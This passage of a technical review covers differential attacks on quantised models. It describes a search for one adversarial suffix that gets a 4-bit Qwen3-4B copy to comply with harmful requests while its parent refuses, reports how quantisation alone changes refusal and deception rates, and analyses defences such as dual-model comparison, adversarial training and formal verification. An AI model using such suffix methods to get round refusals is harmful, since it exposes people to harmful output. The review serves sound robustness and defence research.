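Finding a separate suffix for each request takes a lot of compute, because the attacker has to run a new search every time. In *Jagged Robustness* (November 2026), Agnihotri, Xu and Vath looked for one suffix that would work on any request. They attacked Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and unlike the earlier study, they compared a BF16 parent with a 4-bit copy.

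Their loss also has one term for each version, summed over the training requests. One term pushes the copy toward an agreeable opening, and the other pushes the parent away from one. Each term stops contributing for a request once its version responds as intended, so the search concentrates on requests that don't yet split the two models. Because the 4-bit model gives no gradients, the search used a version with simulated rounding, as Hao and colleagues' attack on images did. The final test used the real 4-bit model.

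The search used 24 requests, and the test used 426 others. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Judge | Suffix | Parent complied | 4-bit copy complied | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 153 (35.92%) | 188 (44.13%) | 8.22 |
| Language model | Yes | 139 (32.63%) | 197 (46.24%) | 13.62 |
| Refusal phrases | No | 163 (38.26%) | 197 (46.24%) | 7.98 |
| Refusal phrases | Yes | 190 (44.60%) | 341 (80.05%) | 35.45 |

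The two judges nearly agree without the suffix. With it, the phrase judge counts 341 of the copy's replies as compliant, while the model judge counts only 197. At least 144 replies, about a third of the total, contained no refusal phrase but didn't really answer the request either. This follows from the loss, which rewards only an agreeable opening. On a sample of 64 requests, the number of the copy's replies that began with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37. The suffix had become a loosely meaningful instruction to use a particular output format, and 41 of the 64 replies used that format.

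As scored by the model judge, the suffix widened the gap by 5.4 points, or 23 requests. With the suffix, the copy complied with 9 more requests and the parent refused 14 more. In the sample of 64, the parent's replies that opened with a refusal rose from 14 to 33, and 16 described the request as unclear or inappropriate. The suffix helps little if an attacker wants harmful answers from the copy, since it produced only 9 more in 426 requests. This result is weaker than the paper's abstract, which describes suffixes that are benign for the full model but jailbreak the quantised one.

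Agnihotri and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but Kaya's study allows a rough estimate. In that study, the gap between a related Qwen3-4B model and its 4-bit copy on 400 prompts had a 95% interval of about 3.7 points either way. The 5.4-point gain is the difference between two such gaps. If those gaps are about as noisy as Kaya's and vary independently, the gain's 95% interval is about 5 points either way, which only just excludes zero. This estimate leaves out random variation in the search itself, since a second run would have produced a different suffix.

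A useful control would have been an unoptimised suffix of the same length, or one optimised only on the copy, because any odd text at the end of a prompt might make the parent refuse more often.

### Reconciling the two studies

PrecisionDiff split FP16 from BF16 on 84% of requests, but the Qwen3-4B suffix barely affected the 4-bit copy. These results seem surprising because a 4-bit copy differs from its parent far more than FP16 differs from BF16, so the 4-bit copy should be easier to split from its parent.

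Much of this probably comes from differences in what each attack had to do. PrecisionDiff could fit a suffix to one request and needed only one success in up to 500 steps. The Qwen3-4B suffix had to work, unchanged, on 426 requests not used in the search. It did much better on its own 24 training requests, where the copy went from complying with one request fewer than the parent to complying with six more, as scored by the model judge.

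The judging methods explain another part of the difference. PrecisionDiff's rates are based on phrase matching, which also makes the Qwen3-4B suffix look powerful, with a gap of 35 points. Some of PrecisionDiff's successes are presumably replies that begin by agreeing but don't provide what was requested. Nobody seems to have measured how many, but running a model judge over PrecisionDiff's existing replies would be an easy way to find out.

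The two studies also tested different models. The four in PrecisionDiff's main table date from 2023, and developers have since had time to train against suffix attacks. The effect of this difference is unclear because neither study ran its method on the other's models.

### 4-bit copies with no suffix

The 8-point gap Qwen3-4B showed before any attack is larger than the increase from the suffix. Other 2026 studies find that compression alone can change how often a model refuses, sometimes substantially.

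Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format. Eleven were 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. Seven of these refused harmful requests 12 to 68 points less often than their parents, while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or rose. A developer who checked only quality would have approved all seven. The refusal rate changed by less than 3 points for copies in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for running models on ordinary computers.

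The size of these effects again depends on the judge. The largest fall among the GPTQ copies was 68 points on Kadadekar's main refusal measure, while the largest change was 51 points according to a model judge.

Kaya found that the direction of the change can vary as well. On 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, against 45.0% for its parent. The copy also refused more harmless prompts written in the same style, so its lower compliance doesn't simply mean it was safer. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied more than its parent, but only when the reply already had a compliant beginning. In that case, according to the model judge, the copy continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, against 18.0% for the parent.

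To test whether any error of that size would have the same effect, Kaya replaced the rounding error with equally large random errors. Across six such versions of each model, the shifts went in both directions and averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error appeared to reverse the shift, and doubling the error made it larger. Khan and T found no evidence that rounding differs from random noise of the same size, but they compared how well disagreement with a damaged copy predicts a model's wrong answers, while Kaya measured whether the changed replies shifted toward complying or refusing. Kaya's Q4_K_M copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for example, changed the judge's label on 15.8% and 11.5% of requests, with no significant shift in the overall rate. Each copy therefore needs its own test, even when another copy of the same model at the same number of bits has passed.

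### Tasks other than refusal

Agnihotri and colleagues also ran unattacked copies of Qwen3-4B on other tests, with 300 samples each. The 4-bit copy went along with requests to deceive 53.67% of the time, compared with 42.67% for the parent. It succeeded on 57.67% of ordinary requests from real users, down from the parent's 66.00%, but its truthfulness score hardly changed.

A refusal test can easily mislead, because a model that can no longer write a clear refusal may look willing to help. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, appeared to comply with more harmful requests at 4 bits, with the rate rising from 56.67% to 77.56%. But 42% of the 4-bit copy's replies were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, against about 3% for the parent.

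In medicine, the effect of quantization depends heavily on the model. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 4-bit GPTQ copies lost between 0% and 19.7% of their parents' accuracy on one set of medical questions. Averages can also hide the most important losses. On a broader health test, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 3.0% overall but by 26.8% on emergencies.

*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found that quantised models often withstood adversarial code-generation prompts better than their full-precision originals. The prompts were not designed to fool only the quantised model, so they are closer to plain PGD than to DIVA.

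Code and mathematics would be good subjects for a two-model search because a program can check whether an answer is right, so the result wouldn't depend on which judge the researchers chose.

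## Detecting and reducing the disagreement

The most direct defence is to run each input on both models and compare the answers. This exposes every successful differential attack, because the attack succeeds only if the parent is right and the compressed copy is wrong. An operator who checks only the parent will miss it. The comparison misses images that lead both models to the same wrong answer, so an attacker who expects it could switch to an ordinary attack that transfers between the models.

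The trouble is that the models also disagree on ordinary inputs. Suppose a firm's devices receive a million inputs, of which 100 are successful differential attacks:

| Natural disagreement | False alarms | Attacks found | Attacks as a share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | about 70,000 | 100 | 0.14% |
| 0.62% | about 6,200 | 100 | 1.6% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 100 | 17% |

The first rate is typical of the quantised ImageNet classifiers that Hao and colleagues tested. The other two come from the ResNet-20 and LeNet-5 pairs that Tian and colleagues list. At 7%, an engineer who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need more than 580 hours to find the 100 attacks. The true rate for ImageNet is probably higher, because the 7% leaves out photographs that both models misclassify but label differently, which would also set off the alarm.

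Customers' complaints alone don't help much in detecting attacks. The quantised ResNet50 made 1,510 mistakes on 30,000 photographs that its parent got right, or about 50,000 in a million. If customers were equally likely to report a natural mistake of this kind and an attack, only about one in 500 of those reports would involve an attack, and compression alone would explain the rest.

The alarm rate also changes with conditions. In tests by Hu and colleagues, fog sharply raised disagreements on digits, so bad weather could cause a burst of alarms that looks like an attack.

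### Confidence thresholds

An operator can reduce false alarms by ignoring disagreements in which either model is unsure. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR10, Hu and colleagues found a top probability of at least 0.8 in about a fifth of disagreements. If a threshold at that level removed four-fifths of the false alarms in the 7% case and missed no attacks, about 14,000 false alarms would remain, and attacks would make up 0.7% of all alarms.

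It would miss some attacks, though. For example, it would not flag the pineapple image, because both models' confidence was below 80%. It would still flag the Nicolas Cage image, since each model was more than 93% confident of a different name.

The confidence delta looks like a better signal. DIVA raises it several-fold on average, and an operator who doesn't know the correct label can use the parent's answer instead. But false alarms come from natural inputs with unusually large deltas, and Hao and colleagues report only averages. Some natural disagreements are probably as stark as the attacks, since in 226 of those on CIFAR10 a model's top answer led by more than 95 points.

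An attacker who knows the threshold can also keep the gap between the two models below it. DIVA keeps widening the gap until it runs out of steps, even though the attack succeeds as soon as the copy's answer changes. Stopping at that point would make the image hard to tell apart from the natural disagreements, but it would also leave the image close to the copy's decision boundary, where camera noise or recompression could easily undo the attack.

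### The cost of a second model

Running the parent on every input defeats the purpose of compression, because the operator could then just use the parent's answer. It makes more sense to compare the two models on a sample of inputs. If the firm checks a random 1% of the million inputs, it can expect about 700 alarms and one attack, and there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no attacks.

Sending the parent only the inputs on which the copy's top answer has only a small lead would catch many natural disagreements, since their margins tend to be small. It would catch attacks poorly. The copy's answer led by at least 58 points on the pineapple image and at least 91 points on the Cage image, so neither image would go to the parent.

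Checking a compressed model against a second compressed copy would use fewer resources than checking it against the parent. Khan and T tested this idea on ordinary mistakes by having an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B answer multiple-choice questions and a 6-bit copy read the same questions. Their best score for flagging mistakes was one minus the probability the 6-bit copy gave to the 8-bit copy's answer. They compared it with the entropy of the 8-bit copy's probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the options and requires no extra model run.

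The two signals detected wrong answers about equally well. On 4,199 held-out questions, the chance that a random wrong answer scored as more suspicious than a random right one was 68.4% with the second copy and 68.2% with entropy alone. On the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 76.6% and 76.7%. Combining the signals added 0.9 points on the smaller model and 0.3 on the larger. The second copy mostly provides the same information as the first copy's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two scores on the smaller model.

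The 6-bit pass read about three-quarters as much data from memory as the 8-bit pass. A full 8-bit pass with the answer options in a different order worked better for similar memory traffic, raising the 68.2% to 73.2%. Where a larger model was available, sending it the highest-entropy questions worked better still for the same traffic.

Two examples show why the comparison does so poorly on ordinary mistakes. The 8-bit copy correctly answered a question about water vapour in rising air with a probability of 0.816, but the 6-bit copy gave that answer a probability of only 0.309, which caused a false alarm. On a question about developed countries, the two copies chose the same wrong answer, with probabilities of 0.972 and 0.961. Comparing the copies can't reveal a mistake that both inherit from their parent.

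The choice of second copy also matters. The 3-bit copy disagreed most with confident answers, so one measure of disagreement scored only 41% with it, which is worse than guessing.

None of these questions contained an attack. A differential attack differs from an ordinary mistake in that the parent gets the attacked input right, so comparing the copy with its parent still catches every successful attack. But an operator can't count on the comparison to catch enough ordinary mistakes, beyond those already flagged by the copy's low confidence, to justify running the parent.

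### Adversarial training

Adversarial training aims to make attacks fail in the first place. At each step, the training program attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images:

min_θ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

In adversarial training, the inner maximization finds the attack, usually with PGD, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. Because the attack is run repeatedly, adversarial training takes much more compute than ordinary training, so developers typically apply it only to the full-precision parent.

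Hao and colleagues quantised a ResNet50 that others had trained this way, then attacked it with the same bound and number of steps as in their main tests. PGD had a top-1 success rate of 10.5%, and DIVA with c = 5 had 12.8%. Both rates are far below those on their ordinary quantised models, where DIVA succeeded on more than 92% of images. The comparison is rough, because they ran the robust pair in PyTorch and the ordinary pairs in TensorFlow, and they don't report results for an ordinary pair in PyTorch.

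Despite the low success rates, the copy classified only 22.63% of the images correctly under PGD and 21.77% under DIVA. If the success rates describe the same images, only the copy was wrong on 12.8% of them under DIVA, and both models were wrong on about 65%. An operator who reran those images on the parent would find most of the errors, but the device would still have made them. Some of the errors may have existed before the attack, since Hao and colleagues don't specify whether they again chose only images that both models labelled correctly.

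The attack can probably do better than 12.8%. Hao and colleagues describe c = 1.5 as the best value for this pair and write that its success rate is "10.1% higher" than PGD's, which was 10.5%. If they mean percentage points, the rate is 20.6%. If they mean a relative increase, it is about 11.6%, which is lower than the rate for c = 5. Only the first reading makes 1.5 the best value, but the wording is ambiguous. With c = 1.5, the attack misled the copy slightly less often than PGD did. The reported difference is 4%, which could also be either relative or in percentage points.

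Hao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leaves less space between the two models' decision boundaries. Ordinary training measures errors only at the training images, so it does little to constrain the boundary elsewhere, and compression can move it. Adversarial training also penalises errors everywhere the attack can reach around each image. Within that region, the parent and the compressed model agree wherever both have learned the right label. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong, and in those places both are often wrong.

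That explanation is plausible but untested, and another effect works against it. A robust model's scores change slowly as the image changes, so a given shift in scores from compression would move the boundary further from the parent's. In the toy classifier, scores fall by 0.6 for each unit of t, so a difference of 0.088 between the two models' scores separates their boundaries by about 0.147. If the scores fell half as fast, the same difference would separate the boundaries by about 0.293. The explanation therefore holds only if adversarial training also reduces the difference in scores or brings the boundaries together in some other way.

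Adversarial training doesn't reliably reduce the effect of compression on unattacked inputs either. Hu and colleagues found that it led to fewer disagreements on wildlife photographs and film reviews from new sources. But on digits and CIFAR10 images, including artificially altered ones, 8-bit TensorFlow Lite compression changed the accuracy of adversarially trained models more than it did for ordinary models, by an average of 0.36 points against 0.09 on digits and 1.02 against 0.20 on CIFAR10.

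### Retraining on the disagreements

A more targeted defence is to train the copy on images on which it and its parent disagree. Li and colleagues did this with altered images found by their tool, CompD. They left out images where the alteration had changed the parent's answer, and labelled the rest with that answer to avoid labelling by hand. They mixed these images with the original training data and fine-tuned the copy at a hundredth of the original learning rate. Fine-tuning on the altered images alone greatly reduced accuracy.

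These are the numbers of CIFAR10 images that misled only the copy, before and after the repair:

| Copy | Images used for the repair | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, pruned | 1,731 → 636 | 829 → 533 |
| ResNet18, pruned | 1,959 → 617 | 991 → 477 |
| DenseNet121, pruned | 1,417 → 513 | 617 → 514 |
| VGG11, quantised | 767 → 0 | 389 → 236 |
| ResNet18, quantised | 554 → 0 | 310 → 219 |
| DenseNet121, quantised | 2,751 → 167 | 1,450 → 330 |

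Two quantised copies stopped making any of the errors they had trained on but still made most of the errors on held-out images, so part of the improvement is memorisation. Across all six copies, held-out errors fell by between 17% and 77%. The repair lowered accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

Even the held-out column overstates the protection against an attacker, because it measures how the repaired copy handles old images, whereas an attacker would run a new search on that copy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a search doesn't find obviously fewer disagreements than before.

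The repaired copies withstood the fast gradient sign method better. With a bound of 8, the quantised DenseNet121's accuracy under attack rose from 23.72% to 51.64%, well above its parent's 32.36%. This is encouraging, but the attack takes only one step, and Li and colleagues don't test the repaired copies against PGD or DIVA. A copy that is much more robust than its parent must respond differently to small changes in the image, so the repair may have created new disagreements in which the parent is wrong.

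The repair may also work less well with more classes. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, the number of images on which a pruned VGG11 disagreed with its parent fell only from 985 to 929. For the quantised copy, it fell from 980 to 387.

Hu and colleagues retrained the parent instead of the compressed model. They added every test input on which the two models disagreed to the training data, trained the parent for another five or ten epochs, and compressed it again. The number of disagreements didn't fall, because new ones replaced the old ones.

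The margin condition suggests that training on an input mainly changes which inputs are at risk. The training can increase the parent's margin on that input, which makes compression less likely to change the prediction there. But the next compression still moves the scores by up to some η, and the retrained model has its own set of inputs with margins below 2η. Training may do more if it also reduces η, as quantisation-aware training tries to do.

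At least one method, DivQAT, increases the difference on purpose. It changes quantisation-aware training so that the copy's behaviour moves away from the parent's, to make the model harder to steal through the copy. Whether this makes differential attacks easier is an open question. A larger difference should help an attacker who has both models, as it did with pruned copies, and it would probably cause more false alarms when an operator compares the two. But an attacker with only the copy has to train a surrogate for the parent on the copy's answers, and the surrogate would be less accurate if the copy behaved less like its parent.

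### Correcting the copy's answers

DREPAIR, a prototype by Tian and colleagues, leaves the compressed copy unchanged and adds a small neural network after it. This network uses the probabilities that the copy gives to each label to estimate the parent's answer. It doesn't process the image, so it takes very little computation to run on a device.

Tian and colleagues trained a corrector for each of their 21 pairs of models on 400 ordinary images and 400 triggering inputs that DFLARE had found. They tested it on another 100 of each, and repeated the process with different splits so that every image served as a test image. On average, the corrector repaired 32.73% of the disagreements and created new ones on 4.17% of the inputs on which the models had agreed. The difference is a net improvement of 28.56%, although the paper's text gives 30.16%.

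The best result was on a pruned LeNet-4, where the corrector repaired 48.48% of the disagreements and created none. On a pruned PlainNet-20 it repaired slightly more, 50.40%, but broke 12.92% of the agreements. The smallest net improvement was 14.50%, on a distilled copy of VGG-16.

These net figures depend on a test set in which half the inputs are disagreements. In ordinary use, agreements are far more common, so even a low rate of new errors can outweigh the repairs. For example, the ResNet-20 pair had 62 natural disagreements in 10,000 images. Its corrector repaired 15.04% of disagreements and broke 0.52% of agreements. At those rates, it would repair about 9 of the 62 and create about 52 new ones, leaving just over 100. By the same calculation, LeNet-1 would go from 9 disagreements to about 42, and LeNet-5 from 5 to about 16.

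At Tian and colleagues' average rates, a corrector reduces the total number of disagreements only if the models already disagree on more than about 11% of inputs. This assumes that the corrector handles natural disagreements as well as the ones DFLARE produces, which they don't test. Training the corrector on a more realistic mix of inputs would probably make it intervene less often, but it would also repair fewer disagreements.

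If the copy gives two images the same probabilities but the parent labels them differently, a corrector that uses only those probabilities will disagree with the parent on at least one of them. Because its target is the parent's answer instead of the true label, the corrector can also replace a correct answer with the parent's mistake.

On the six repaired copies that Tian and colleagues retested, DFLARE still succeeded from every starting image but needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries. An attacker with access to gradients could treat the corrector as another layer of the copy and run DIVA through it. Tian and colleagues also tried the repair on speech recognition but couldn't get a reasonable result. There, the corrector would have to choose whole sentences from a vocabulary of about 977,000 words.

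### Keeping some layers at higher precision

If a few layers cause most of the disagreement, a firm could keep those layers at higher precision and compress the rest. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* proposes this based on its layer analysis, but doesn't test whether it makes prompts on which the two versions disagree harder to find.

The extra memory would be small if the layers were equally large, since keeping 5% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 would raise the average only from 4 bits to 4.6. But the output head, one of the parts that the analysis singled out, can be very large in a small language model. In Qwen3-0.6B, it shares its 156 million weights with the input layer, while the layers that Khan and T quantised hold 440 million. At 16 bits, the head takes up more memory than all those layers do at 4 bits.

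Khan and T's results also suggest that keeping the output head at 16 bits isn't enough. They kept the head, the input layer and the normalisation weights at 16 bits in every copy, and half of the 4-bit copy's answers still differed from the 8-bit copy's. This might help more with a better rounding method and a larger model. Recomputing the head more precisely did help Du and colleagues, but they compared two 16-bit formats, which are much closer to begin with.

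### Proving a limit on the difference

An attack that fails to split two models is weak evidence that they agree, since a better attack might succeed. Formal verification instead tries to prove a statement about every input in a region. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, prove limits on how far quantisation can move a score. Let a be the parent's answer on an image x, and let sₐ and s′ₐ be the parent's and the copy's scores for that answer. Their tool tries to prove that

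|s′ₐ(x′) − sₐ(x′)| < η for every x′ within ε of x

The proof covers every image within the perturbation bound, regardless of how an attacker might find it. But it doesn't guarantee that the two models agree, because it limits only the score for label a. The margin condition requires a limit on every label's score, since another label's score could rise. Even with a limit on all the scores, the tester would have to prove that the parent's margin stays above 2η throughout the region.

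Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, all quantised to 4 bits. Across the nine whole-number inputs that differ from (9, 6) by at most 1 in each coordinate, the largest output error is 0.067. If only the weights were rounded, it would be 0.044, so a method that ignores the rounding of activations would miss about a third of the error.

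Counting cases is impossible for a real image, so the tool starts with a faster calculation. It calculates the range of values each neuron can take in the parent and in the copy, then tracks the range of the difference between them from layer to layer, allowing for the worst possible rounding at each layer. This limits the difference more tightly than calculating the two output ranges separately and subtracting them. If both outputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 1, even if the outputs always rise and fall together.

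The calculated range always contains the true error but can be wider than necessary. For inputs within 3 of (9, 6), the tool's fast calculation puts the error between −0.245 and 0.118. Checking all 49 cases shows that the largest error is 0.152 in absolute value. The fast calculation can therefore prove that the error stays below 0.25 but not that it stays below 0.2, although both are true.

In such a case, the tool uses mixed-integer programming. It writes both networks as linear equations and inequalities, with some whole-number variables that represent the rounding and the on-off behaviour of the neurons. A solver then searches the region for an input on which the error reaches the proposed limit. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the limit is proved. Given enough time, the solver always produces an answer. The ranges from the first calculation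 help by ruling out many combinations in advance.

The same technique can check directly whether the two models give the same label, which researchers call equivalence checking. To rule out a differential attack on an image with correct label y, the solver would look for an altered image x′ within the perturbation bound that meets these conditions:

- s_y(x′) > s_k(x′) for every other label k, so the parent is right
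- s′_j(x′) > s′_y(x′) for some other label j, so the copy is wrong

If no such image exists, no differential attack can succeed within that bound, which is the guarantee an operator would want. Where the parent itself can be misled, this guarantee is also more useful than a limit on the scores, because the first condition excludes those images. The solver has to consider each wrong label j, of which there are nine for digits and 999 for ImageNet.

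The main obstacle to these proofs is the size of the networks. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, quantised to between 4 and 10 bits, for recognising digits and for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. ResNet50's input alone has 150,528 values. Each proof also covers only the region around one input, so a firm can't use it to certify photographs that its devices haven't processed yet.
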